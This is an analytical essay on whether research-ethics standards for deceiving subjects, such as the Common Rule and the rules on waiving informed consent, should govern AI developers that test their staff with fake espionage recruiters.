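# Research-ethics standards for deception, applied to simulated recruitment tests of AI developers' staff

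## Simulated recruitment approaches and the rules on deceiving research subjects

A simulated recruitment approach is a test in which someone working for an employer poses as a foreign agent, a rival company's recruiter or a criminal and tries to recruit one of the employer's staff. The employer wants to see whether the employee, who does not know the recruiter is fake, ignores the offer, reports it, plays along or accepts. Many companies already run a milder test, sending staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and counting who clicks. A fake recruiter goes further because the offer plays on a person's loyalty, ambition or need for money, while a phishing test mostly catches inattention.

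Researchers who study people have used similar deceptions for decades. Psychologists have staged emergencies, hired actors to play fellow volunteers and misdescribed the purpose of their experiments. Since the 1970s, rules have developed on consent, acceptable risk, what researchers owe people afterwards and who has to approve the plan. The drafters had universities and hospitals in mind, and whether the rules legally apply to a company that tests its own staff is a separate question. The rules are still probably the most thorough thinking on when someone may deceive people in order to learn about them.

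### Why AI developers worry about recruiters

Much of what an AI developer most wants to protect is easy to take. Someone with the right access can copy model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Research ideas can get out even more easily. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research institute RAND, that a valuable technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They list 44 ways to steal such ideas. Seven are forms of human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, and they include bribes, extortion, seduction and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation). Experts at the study's workshop ranked human intelligence above every other category of threat.

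The best-documented recruiting of this kind has targeted government workers. After the mass layoffs of US federal staff in 2025, people posing as consultancies and research groups sought out those who had lost their jobs. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes more than 100 linked websites that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, traced to a network using the same tactics. He and his colleagues had earlier judged that a related group of fake firms probably had ties to China. One firm offered to pay a former senior State Department official for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela, weeks before American forces captured that country's president. China's government denies involvement in this kind of espionage.

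It is less clear how well the method works. Nextgov/FCW counted at least five cases in 2025 in which US prosecutors accused current or former government personnel of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, compared with one or two a year before that. Nearly all began with online contact. But several of the offences dated back to 2024 or even 2022, so part of the rise may come from more aggressive prosecution. Lesser also had no clear indication of how many people the 100 websites had persuaded.

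*Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin from the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the usual sequence of a recruitment approach. A recruiter advertises a job on an ordinary platform such as LinkedIn and ranks the applicants by their likely access to secrets. The recruiter then holds a virtual interview and may start probing for government contacts. Next, the candidate writes a trial report on something harmless, such as trade policy. The recruiter waits until after this report to explain that the client needs "more privileged information". At some point, the recruiter usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report and rises with the sensitivity of the material. Some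 people who went along with this have lost their jobs or security clearances, and some have faced prosecution.

Companies are targets too. *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*, the law firm Steptoe's summary of remarks by an FBI official, describes the same progression, in which requests move from innocuous research papers to proprietary company information. It reports that AI-generated personas now act as the recruiters.

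Public evidence is thinner for AI developers. Early in 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI work. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley cited the case in a letter to nine AI companies, reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They drew on the indictment to describe Chinese state programmes that reward researchers abroad for bringing knowledge home, which is an open incentive rather than a secret approach by a stranger. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The charge does not establish guilt, and a hidden device does not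 by itself show that a recruiter was involved.

Anthropic also wrote, in a filing with the US securities regulator before its stock market listing, that people using false identities had already applied for its jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filing described pressure on existing staff by state-backed actors and competitors as something that could happen. The senators were more definite about coercion, citing an April 2025 report that the Chinese government intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on advanced AI, and that those with relatives or money in mainland China are the most exposed.

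The recruitment threat is well established for governments and plausible for AI developers, though the evidence for developers is fragmentary. To justify deceiving its staff, a developer will have to say how likely the danger is, and it cannot simply rely on the State Department's record.

### What security guidance says about testing people

Ordinary background checks turn up criminal records and false credentials, but they cannot reveal who would be vulnerable to blackmail or coercion, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes. Leading developers have conceded that their present defences cannot stop a sophisticated insider who works with a state intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). One conventional response is to assess people before trusting them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel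 security, includes psychological assessment in a rigorous regime, to find weaknesses that might predispose someone to turn. A fake recruiter is attractive because the test shows what a person does when an offer arrives, whereas a psychological assessment only predicts behaviour from interviews and questionnaires.

The published guidance stops short of recommending simulated recruitment approaches. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. Level 2 introduces security training. Level 3 adds spot checks on whether employees follow security rules, and software that flags unusual behaviour on company systems. Level 4 adds surveillance for insider risk, a duty to report relationships, and the canary trap, the only measure on their lists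 that clearly involves deceiving insiders. In a canary trap, an organisation plants false information, often in a slightly different version for each recipient, so that it can trace a leak to its source. This catches a person who is already leaking without tempting anyone else to leak.

In its 2024 work on securing model weights, RAND also advised AI companies to bring in outside "red teams", specialists who attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to simulate relevant threat actors. A state that wanted model weights might well try to recruit an employee, so the advice could be read broadly to include fake recruiters. But it is too general to settle how far such a simulation may go with an individual employee.

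There is no well-known case of an AI developer running simulated recruitment approaches on its staff. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates its public and private meeting rooms. According to the same account, Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles that watch its own employees, and runs vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The measures described do not include fake recruiters, but this is weak evidence that no developer uses them. A company that ran such tests would have good reason to keep quiet, because staff who had read about them would suspect every headhunter who wrote to them.

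It is unclear whether any agency routinely sends fake foreign recruiters to employees it has no reason to suspect, but governments do related things. FBI agents posed as representatives of a foreign country to catch a US Navy engineer, though they were investigating a suspect who had already tried to sell submarine secrets. An experiment reported in 2019 by researchers at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga was closer to a test. They used fake Facebook pages and profiles to draw information from soldiers on a military exercise, and identified about 150 of them.

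### Four example tests

"Simulated recruitment" can range from a single message to weeks of blackmail, so a verdict on one test is a poor guide to judging another. The four hypothetical tests below are ordered from mild to severe. In each, the employer tests an employee whom it does not suspect of anything and who has heard nothing about the test in advance.

In the contact test, a fake recruiter sends the employee one message on a professional networking site. The sender claims to work for a small advisory firm, praises the employee's background and proposes a paid conversation about trends in the field. The sender doesn't ask for anything confidential. The test ends when the employee reports or answers the message, or after two weeks if they do neither, and nobody follows up.

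The information test simulates what would follow a reply, using the sequence in the Five Eyes bulletin. A fake consultancy interviews the employee online, commissions a harmless trial report and pays a few hundred dollars for it. Then it offers several times as much for non-public information about the employee's work, such as which training methods the team has abandoned or how large its next model will be. The test ends when the employee refuses, reports the contact or hands something over. Anything handed over goes to the employer's security team. The test may last several weeks, long enough for the employee to come to like their contact.

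In the bribe test, a fake buyer offers a large sum, say $500,000, without a cover story, for a copy of the company's model weights or for login credentials that would give access to them. No reasonable employee could mistake this for consulting. The tester stops when the employee agrees, before the employee copies anything, but by then the employee has agreed to what he or she believes is a serious crime.

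The threat test uses fear instead of money to pressure the employee. A fake adversary claims to hold compromising material about the employee, or mentions by name a parent living abroad, and demands cooperation. The test ends when the employee gives in, refuses or goes to the security team, or when the tester calls it off. Until then, the employee has good reason to believe the danger is real.

These tests measure different things. The contact test mostly measures whether people report odd messages. A reply to a recruiter is no sign of disloyalty, since people often answer recruiters and decent employees hear out offers they don't intend to take. *DOGE Danger*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS, recounts how technology staff at the US Defense Department met a military representative of the United Arab Emirates who was offering them jobs. None of those who spoke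 to the journalist Kim Zetter planned to accept. RAND's experts worried most about employees unintentionally giving away information in casual conversation, and the information test comes closest to measuring that. The bribe and threat tests measure how people act under a temptation or fear they might never have faced without the test, and that behavior is rarer and much harder to interpret.

### Who judges a deceptive study, and by what principles

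In the United States, a researcher who wants to mislead volunteers normally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines research on people before it starts and can approve it, require changes or reject it. Other countries call such a body a research ethics committee or research ethics board. Under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46 in the health department's regulations), a board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the decision. The board can also suspend a study that is causing unexpected serious harm. Its role is greater when a study is covert, because people who do not know they are in an experiment cannot read a consent form and decline to take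 part, so they depend on the board to object for them.

In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for forty years while letting them believe they were receiving care. In response, Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and the commission's 1979 Belmont Report named the three principles behind the Common Rule.

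Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. Deception takes away part of that decision, so it needs a strong reason and a way to give back as much of the choice as possible. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing benefits and minimizing risks, so a deceiver has to count the distress and lost trust that the lie itself causes, as well as the study's other effects. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, so a deceiver may not pick people merely because they are easy to reach or badly placed to complain. Security concerns can conflict with justice. Banks and Grassley asked each of the nine companies how many Chinese nationals it employs, and a developer that took the question as a sign of where the risk lies might aim its fake recruiters at those employees.

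Research ethics also distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. Researchers deceive people when they tell them something false or deliberately lead them to believe it. Incomplete disclosure means leaving out something true, such as the exact hypothesis, so that knowing it does not change how people behave. For example, a developer's disclosure is incomplete if it tells staff that it is studying how they handle outside messages, but not that it is mainly interested in messages from recruiters. If the developer writes those messages itself under an invented name, it is deceiving its staff. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a well-chosen omission can mislead people as much as a lie, but all four example tests are clearly deceptive because the recruiter, the firm and the offer are invented.

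Employees in simulated recruitment tests have not agreed to take part in anything, unlike the subjects of most deceptive experiments. A volunteer in a psychology laboratory, for example, may hear a false account of the study but knows that there is one. For research under the Common Rule, a review board would therefore have to waive or alter the usual requirement of informed consent, which it may do only on set conditions.

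Several other codes cover similar ground, and their wording has changed between versions. The current Common Rule is the revised text, which most institutions have had to follow since January 2019. The American Psychological Association's ethics code dates from 2002, with amendments that took effect in 2010 and 2017, and includes a standard on deception in research. The association has spent several years preparing a full revision. Canada's three federal research agencies require the institutions they fund to follow the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*. Its current version, TCPS 2 (2022), treats deception and what it calls partial disclosure together, as departures from ordinary consent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, covers medical research and has no separate rule on deception. However, it requires researchers to inform participants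 of a study's aims and methods, and none of the four example tests could meet that requirement as they stand.

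## Research, operations and whether the rules bind an employer

An AI developer that sends its staff a fake recruiter and keeps the results to itself is almost certainly outside the Common Rule, for two separate reasons. The test is probably not research as the rule defines it, and no federal agency is funding it. A plan to publish, a university partner or a government grant can change whether the rule applies, even if the employee's experience of the test is the same.

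### What counts as research

The regulation at 45 CFR 46.102(l) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?*, Millersville University's guide for its own researchers, describes an investigation as systematic if it follows a methodical plan and addresses a well-defined question, and knowledge as generalizable if it is expected to add to a scholarly field. The regulation does not define "generalizable", and *Key Definitions*, guidance from the University of Texas at Tyler, leaves the meaning to each review board, so two boards could classify the same recruitment test differently.

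It is much clearer that the employees would be human subjects. The term includes people an investigator obtains information about by interacting with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A message from an invented recruiter is an interaction.

The word "designed" causes most of the difficulty, because it makes a test's purpose matter more than its method. A developer could pick 400 employees at random, send half one version of a recruiter's message and half another, analyse the replies rigorously, and still not be doing research in the legal sense.

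### The same test kept private, published, or run with a university

Suppose the developer runs that contact test to improve its staff's security training and doesn't share the results outside the company. The usual view, stated in the *Research Policy Term Definition* from UTMB, a medical university in Texas, is that an activity designed to improve internal practices is not research.

If the security team finds the results interesting and publishes them two years later, that does not change what the team designed the test to do. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule for the US health department, takes this position in its guidance on hospital quality improvement. It says that an intention to publish does not by itself make a project research, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. But the test is research, on any ordinary reading,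 if the developer designed it to learn which approaches work on AI researchers in general, so that other companies could use the findings.

Even then, the Common Rule probably would not bind the developer. *To what does this policy apply?* (eCFR, 2026) limits the rule to research "conducted, supported or otherwise subject to regulation by" a federal agency. A company that pays for its own study of its own staff usually has no such link. A contract to supply the Pentagon with a model would not ordinarily create one, because the government would be buying the model and not the personnel study. Companies that test new drugs do face federal rules on human subjects whoever pays, but those rules cover medical products. State law can reach further. Maryland requires anyone who does research on human subjects there to follow the federal regulations, with or without federal money, so a developer with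 staff in Maryland would need to consider carefully whether its test meets the definition of research.

If the developer brings in a university, which rules apply depends on who pays and who does the work. Under a federal grant, the whole federal rule applies, including board approval and the conditions for waiving or altering consent. If the developer pays, the university's own policy usually decides. Institutions that take federal research money sign an assurance, a written promise to follow the rule, and many once extended that promise to all their research. Geisinger, a US hospital system, noted in its summary of the revised rule that assurances now cover only research that federal agencies conduct or support. An earlier government proposal, described in Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research*, would have covered every study at any institution receiving government funding, even studies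 that a drug company paid for. Many universities still send all research on people to their boards under their own policies.

A company can also avoid review by a university's board by carrying out the deception itself. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional tone of the posts shown to 689,003 users, and in 2014 it published the results with academic co-authors. Cornell University's board concluded that it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell professor had seen only the results. The journal printed an expression of concern about consent but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A developer could split a recruitment test in the same way, with its own staff playing the recruiter and a professor analysing anonymous totals.

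### An insurer, three students and a borderline project

*Sit Back, Relax, And Tell Me All Your Secrets* (Kirk, Foreman and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that is hard to classify as research or operations. In 2016 a local insurance company asked a cybersecurity centre at Middle Georgia State University for a team to test the company's employees. Three students spent a month reading the literature, rehearsed on each other and wrote a script for deceptive phone calls. The agreement let them try to trick staff in person, by phone and remotely, but barred them from disclosing the results outside the company for two years.

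The students searched the company's rubbish and found accident reports, credit card statements and requests for sponsorship cheques. One caller used a cheque request to pose as someone chasing a payment, won an employee's trust and tried to have the money sent to another account. The employee said this was not possible. Another caller rang the person named on a credit card statement, claimed the card had fraudulent charges and asked for its expiry date and security code. The employee was surprised, could not recall the numbers and offered to contact the bank that evening. The caller left a phone number, and the students did not follow up. The staff generally gave away very little on the phone, and the company's worst weaknesses were its unlocked outside doors and unshredded paper.

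The insurer wanted to know whether its training worked, and the university wanted to give students practice. Kirk and colleagues present their article as an account of an active learning opportunity. None of this is clearly aimed at producing generalizable knowledge. But they also describe one of the calls as an experiment and draw lessons for other businesses, and they published the article in an academic journal. They report that the project met "any required" review board applications, so it is unclear whether a board ever examined the calls.

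Kirk and colleagues do not describe anyone debriefing the employees. The credit card call is the most troubling part, because it used a person's own finances to test their employer's security. Kirk and colleagues present the target's shock as the moment when an attacker should strike. An employee who believed the caller would have been left worried about fraud, whether the call was a class exercise, a service to a client or research.

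### The comparison with hospitals

Hospitals have argued about the same boundary for longer. They constantly change how they work and measure the results, and much of this quality-improvement work looks like an experiment. The best-known dispute concerned a five-step checklist for preventing infections from catheters. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped intensive-care units across Michigan introduce it, tracked infections and, in 2006, reported a large fall. In 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections found that the project was research on human subjects and had not gone through proper review. Many doctors were appalled that the rules might block simple safety measures such as hand-washing and checklists. Early in 2008 the office said that hospitals could keep using the checklist without following the research rules, because they would now be applying a proven method rather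 than studying it.

If a hospital may change its procedures and count infections without review by a research board, a developer can presumably change its training and count the reports its security team receives. The comparison works for the contact test, which resembles a drill and mainly produces a count.

"Quality improvement" is a weaker justification for the bribe test than for the Michigan hospital's activity. The Michigan patients received care that nearly all of them would have wanted, and nobody lied to them. An employee in the bribe test receives a false offer of $500,000, which does them no good and may harm them. The label fits both activities if it only means that an organisation is trying to get better at something, but the hospital's activity was acceptable mainly because the patients themselves stood to gain.

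### The national-security exclusion

The revised Common Rule also lists activities that it does not count as research. One exclusion covers criminal investigations. Another, which the Karmanos Cancer Institute reproduces in its guidance, covers "authorized operational activities" that serve national security, including intelligence, military and homeland-security work. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify.

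The national security exclusion applies only if an agency decides that an activity qualifies, so an AI developer could not claim it for its own test by arguing that keeping model weights from a foreign state is a national security mission. If a US intelligence agency ran a fake approach against the developer's staff and classed it as operational, the agency would probably be outside the rule. A developer that ran the same test by itself would have to rely on the ordinary reasons for being outside the rule, namely that the test has no research purpose or no federal support.

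Despite the exclusion, intelligence and defense agencies must follow the rule when they do research. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency among its examples of agencies that apply the policy to research they conduct or support. The CIA is also subject to Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 to govern US intelligence activities. Section 2.10 bars intelligence agencies from sponsoring, contracting for or conducting research on human subjects except under the health department's guidelines, and calls for documented informed consent as those guidelines require. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, the 1991 notice that introduced the Common Rule, states that the order requires the CIA to conform to the rule. The restriction goes back to the 1970s, when investigations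 revealed that the CIA had given drugs to people without their knowledge.

However, section 2.10 of the order restricts only research, and the health department's regulations now do not count authorized operations as research. The section therefore probably does not apply to an agency that tests loyalty as part of its operations, but it probably does apply to an agency that pays a contractor to study what makes people accept bribes. A developer acting alone is not an intelligence agency, so the order does not apply to it, but a developer that took an agency's money for such a study would have to check whether the order applied.

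Secrecy has not traditionally been a reason to lower the standard for research. In the 1990s a presidential advisory committee on Cold War radiation experiments accepted that classified research on people might sometimes serve the national interest. But it wanted such research to be rare, and worried about exceptions to consent and the lack of special review.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

No amendment has yet changed these answers. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treated the revised rule as the one in force. An October 2024 regulation, which appears in HHS's *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024), aligned the separate protections for groups such as prisoners and children with the revised rule but did not change the rule itself.

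The US health department is considering a larger change, with clearer terms, wider exemptions for some low-risk research and lighter review of trivial changes to approved studies (HHS, *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*). In July, an association of public universities listed the plan as being at the proposed-rule stage (APLU, *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary*, 2026). *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reports that the department also wants to redefine "undue influence", improper pressure that can invalidate consent. A new definition could matter to employees, who may find it hard to refuse an employer's request.

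The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* did not list the proposal among the rules awaiting White House review in early December 2026. Significant rules normally go through that review before publication, so a draft is probably not imminent. Wider exemptions might make it easier for a university to join a contact test. The department's description does not suggest any plan to extend the rule to private employers.

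### Why an employer might follow the standards anyway

If the law leaves most employers free to run these tests as they like, the case for research standards has to rest on ethics and prudence. It can be set out in four premises:

1. A simulated recruitment approach does to an employee much the same thing that a deceptive study does to its subjects.
2. The harm to the deceived person does not depend on whether anyone publishes the results or hopes to generalize from them.
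3. Preventing that kind of harm is a main purpose of the research rules.
4. Nothing else reliably prevents it when an employer runs the test.

If all four hold, an employer should meet the standards or protect its staff equally well in some other way.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. All four example tests mislead people, record what they do and may distress them. Unlike most research subjects, the employees did not volunteer.

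For premise 2, *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research* (Mouton, Malan and colleagues, 2015) discusses radio pranks, security tests and academic research together, because all three can use the same tricks on people who have not consented. The paper warns that employees who fall for a security test can feel guilty, and that this can lead to further harm. One of its examples is the call in which two Australian radio presenters posed as the Queen and Prince Charles to get news from a London hospital about Prince William's wife. A nurse who had put the call through later killed herself. That was an extreme case with a worldwide audience, so it is little guide to how often deception does serious damage. But the presenters were not doing research, and that did not make the call any safer for the nurse.

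Publishing a test can cause harm, since a careless article can expose someone. But an unpublished test can be more dangerous in one respect, because the results stay with the people who decide the employee's pay, promotion and dismissal. A university researcher rarely has that power over a subject.

The Belmont Report distinguishes research from "practice", which is why a doctor does not need a review board before treating a patient. It describes practice as work designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client. Someone might cite this distinction against premise 3, but a recruitment test is for the employer and perhaps the public, so the reason for trusting doctors with more freedom does not apply to fake recruiters.

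Premise 4 is the least secure. Employees have some legal protection, for example against invasions of privacy, and a test that used real blackmail could break the criminal law. But legal remedies mostly come after the damage is done, and an employee who never learns of the test cannot use them. Macnish and van der Ham (2020), in *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice*, find that private-sector security research typically has no governance structure, so people who want ethical advice before a test have no obvious place to get it.

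University boards can also fail to review risky research. Macnish and van der Ham examine a project called Encore, whose researchers put a script on web pages that, without visitors' knowledge, made their browsers try to open sites their governments might be censoring. The script collected measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran, where trying to reach a banned site can attract the attention of the security services. Boards at two leading US universities declined to review the project formally, reasoning that it did not collect personally identifiable information and was not human subjects research. An employer that took only the definition of human subjects research from research ethics could make the same mistake. It needs a justification for the lie, limits on risk, care for people afterwards and a reviewer who can reject the test, whether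 on a university board or one the company sets up.

There is also a practical reason. Kirk and colleagues, who favour security testing, warn that a deceptive test permanently changes the relationship between employees and managers, and that staff may come to see management as an adversary. A developer needs its employees to report strange approaches promptly, so a test that shows how 400 people respond to a recruiter would not be worth running if it left them less willing to talk to the security team.

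### Objections

Testing staff with a fake recruiter can be seen as another form of workplace inspection. Employers already have authority over their staff, and they inspect work, monitor company computers, hold fire drills and hire mystery shoppers, mostly without asking permission.

The objection has some force for the contact test, particularly if the message comes to a work account and the developer only wants to know whether people report it. It weakens as the test moves away from the job. Authority to inspect an employee's work does not obviously extend to exploiting their debts or frightening them about a parent abroad. Research ethics also treats power over a subject as grounds for more care. Gill quotes a guide that gives a supervisor recruiting subordinates as an example of undue influence, because the relationship pressures them to agree. In a covert test the employee cannot agree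 or refuse, and the employer uses its power afterwards, when it decides what to do about the result.

A related objection is based on the employment contract. People who take jobs handling valuable secrets could have worked elsewhere, and they accept duties to protect those secrets, often in writing. Some also sign clauses that allow monitoring and security tests.

An employee who promises to report suspicious contacts has not agreed to let the employer stage them. A general clause about "security testing" might reasonably cover imitation phishing emails, which many people expect. Few would read it as permission for several weeks of false friendship with a consultant, and fewer still as permission for blackmail. A clause would be stronger evidence of consent if it described fake recruiters plainly and staff could decline without losing their jobs. But an employer that wrote such a clause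 would be asking for advance consent to deception, as research ethics recommends, so the objection that staff have already agreed by contract is strongest when the employer has already adopted part of the standard.

The last objection is that research ethics makes it harder to find out what works than to act in ignorance. Michelle Meyer, a US legal scholar and bioethicist, made the point about companies in her 2015 article *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*. An A/B test gives one version of something to some people and another version to others, and compares the results. Meyer observed that people often condemn a company for running one, though they would have accepted either version if the company had imposed it on everyone without evidence. She called this the "A/B illusion". In 2019 she and her colleagues reported 16 studies with nearly 6,000 participants that found the pattern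 in several fields. In one scenario a hospital could print safety precautions on doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or compare the two, and participants tended to like the comparison least.

A developer could apply this reasoning to itself. It can introduce ineffective compulsory training, or software that scans everyone's messages, without ethics review, but it faces questions about consent and debriefing if it first tries to measure whether its staff can recognize a recruiter.

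Researchers dispute how general the illusion is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. The objection to harsh recruitment tests stands whichever finding is right. Meyer's examples compare policies that are acceptable on their own, but nobody would accept a policy of having a fake blackmailer threaten every employee. The objection is to the threat itself, which would be just as wrong if the developer measured nothing.

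Meyer's argument is stronger against excessive caution about mild tests. If a developer wants to compare two honest training courses, or two versions of a reminder to report odd messages, heavy review would serve little purpose, and research standards do not require it. Nor do those standards rule out all deception. The ethicists David Resnik and Peter Finn have argued that phishing experiments can go ahead without consent under suitable conditions. Refusing a test also has a downside if the developer's alternative is to monitor everyone's private messages on a hunch. A reviewer should therefore ask what the employer will do if it cannot run the test, and apply the same questions about harm and evidence to that policy.

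## Informed consent and when it may be waived

To get informed consent for the contact test, a developer would have to tell its staff that a recruiter who writes to them this month may be fake, that the company wants to see whether they report the message, and that they may refuse to take part without penalty. Staff who had just read this would not treat the next recruiter's message as they normally would. Researchers often face this problem, and the Common Rule allows a review board to waive or change the consent requirement if it first makes five findings about the study.

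### What consent requires

Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to obtain consent before involving anyone in a study. They must give people a fair chance to consider and discuss the invitation, minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence, and tell them what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. That includes the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, how far the records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions. Researchers must also tell people that taking part is voluntary, that they will not lose anything they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse, and that they can stop at any time.

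A consent form may not ask people to give up legal rights or to release the researcher from liability for negligence. An employer therefore cannot treat a clause in the employment contract as research consent if it requires staff to give up any claim arising from security tests, even if a court would enforce the clause.

A board can waive these requirements entirely or approve an alteration, which lets the researcher leave out or change some of the listed items, such as the study's purpose. Under an alteration, the general conditions still apply, including the duty to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know. A laboratory study with a cover story normally needs only an alteration. All four example tests would need a full waiver because the employees do not know that there is a study.

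A researcher who wants to mislead volunteers about something important must still meet the reasonable-person condition, which no alteration can remove, while one who tells people nothing can ask the board to waive it along with everything else. On paper, then, a wholly covert test can avoid a constraint that applies to a partly honest one, which is slightly odd. The employees' protection depends on how strictly the board makes its findings.

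### The five findings

Before it grants a waiver or an alteration under 46.116(f)(3), the board must find and document that:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration they have requested.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably carry it out with that information in a non-identifiable form.
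4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The board has to make every finding that applies, and a strong case for one cannot make up for failing another. A developer could show that a stolen model would be a national disaster and still be refused a waiver if its test carried more than minimal risk. *Waivers*, from the University of Pittsburgh's policy handbook, draws the same conclusion for deception in general, stating that the regulations "make no provision" for deceiving people in research that poses more than minimal risk.

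The threat test poses more than minimal risk by any plausible measure, because people do not ordinarily believe that a stranger may hurt their parents. A later section covers how boards measure minimal risk.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the same five findings for medical studies, two commenters objected that waiving consent conflicts with standards such as the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki. The FDA replied in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) that a board weighs respect for persons against the good a study can do, and that the balance favours useful research when the risk is very low and the other findings hold. It added that researchers also show respect by protecting people's rights and telling them about the study later. This is a reasonable defence of mild covert research, but it does not support harsher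 tests, because it assumes that the risk is very low.

### When a study is impracticable without a waiver

"Practicably" is the word a security team is most likely to misread. In a published 2008 letter, the HHS advisory committee on human research protections stressed that consent can be waived only if requiring it would make the research itself impracticable, not merely because obtaining it would be troublesome.

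The usual ground for waiving consent is scientific validity. Asking for consent can ruin a study because people who know its purpose behave differently, or because those who agree to take part differ from those who do not. The committee also accepted some ethical grounds, for example that contacting people to ask for consent might distress them or expose their identity. But it said that convenience, cost and speed are not enough on their own to justify a waiver.

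The FDA reads "impracticable" in much the same way. Researchers do not have to show that a study would be impossible with consent. A long delay can qualify if the delay itself raises ethical or scientific concerns, as when researchers would need several years to collect new samples from patients with a rare disease. A researcher's reluctance to ask for consent does not justify a waiver. Boards seem to vary, and one commenter told the agency that some treat "impracticable" as "impossible" while others defer to investigators who resist asking.

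A developer's security team has the right kind of argument for waiving consent if it says that asking for consent would distort the results. It might argue, for example, that people who have just read about fake recruiters will report almost every odd message for weeks, so the test can't measure the reporting rate in an ordinary month. If the team says only that collecting 400 signatures would take three months and annoy everyone, it is describing an inconvenience, which doesn't justify a waiver.

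Even that argument justifies only limited secrecy. The finding concerns the waiver that the researchers have *requested*, so they must show that a narrower one would not be enough. A warning that names the week and the platform would probably spoil the contact test, but a form of authorized deception might not. The developer would tell staff at hiring that it sometimes sends fake recruiters, and let them opt out. If the test would still work after such a notice, the developer does not need to waive consent entirely.

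A developer could also abuse the practicability criterion, because the advisory committee judged practicability by the aims in the researchers' own protocol. If the developer defined its aim as measuring the share of unwarned employees who accept $500,000 for the model weights, surprise would be necessary by definition. A board can respond with the general criteria for approving any study, which require sound design, no unnecessary risk, and risks that are reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge. It could ask what the developer would do with the result. If the sensible response to a 1% acceptance rate and to a 5% rate is the same, namely to ensure that no employee can copy the weights alone, the company can introduce that safeguard without running the test.

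### Identifiable information

The requirement about identifiable information came in with the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, while the other four date from 1991. Its drafters modelled it on a US medical privacy rule, following the principle that researchers should use information without names whenever they can.

Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, and an employee's reply to a recruiter on a personal account fits that description well. For the contact test, however, the developer mostly needs to know how many people reported the message, how many answered and how many did neither. An outside firm could send the messages, match them to reports and return only totals, and the developer would lose little of value for training.

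The bribe test is different because the employer will probably want to know who said yes. The employer could argue that names are essential to the test's aim, which would satisfy the requirement on a literal reading. But a test meant to identify untrustworthy individuals is closer to an investigation than to research, and the employer would be running it on people it has no reason to suspect. Collecting names would also make it much harder for a board to find that the waiver does not harm employees.

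### Rights and welfare

A board must find that the waiver itself will not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare, which is a separate question from whether the study is risky. The HHS advisory committee suggested that boards consider whether any other law gives people a right to consent, whether the subjects as a group would object if they knew about the waiver, and whether they would think it could harm them.

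Its examples show that the harm need not be physical. A researcher who wanted twenty years of identifiable student grades would not qualify for a waiver, because federal law generally gives students control over the release of those records. A study that used placentas without consent might not qualify in a community where the placenta has special meaning.

A developer could overlook participants' legal rights when planning a test. The information test includes an online interview, which the tester would naturally want to record. In California, where several leading AI developers are based, it is generally a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part, and no research board can waive that requirement. The developer could have the interviewer take notes instead, but it would have to plan for this before the first call.

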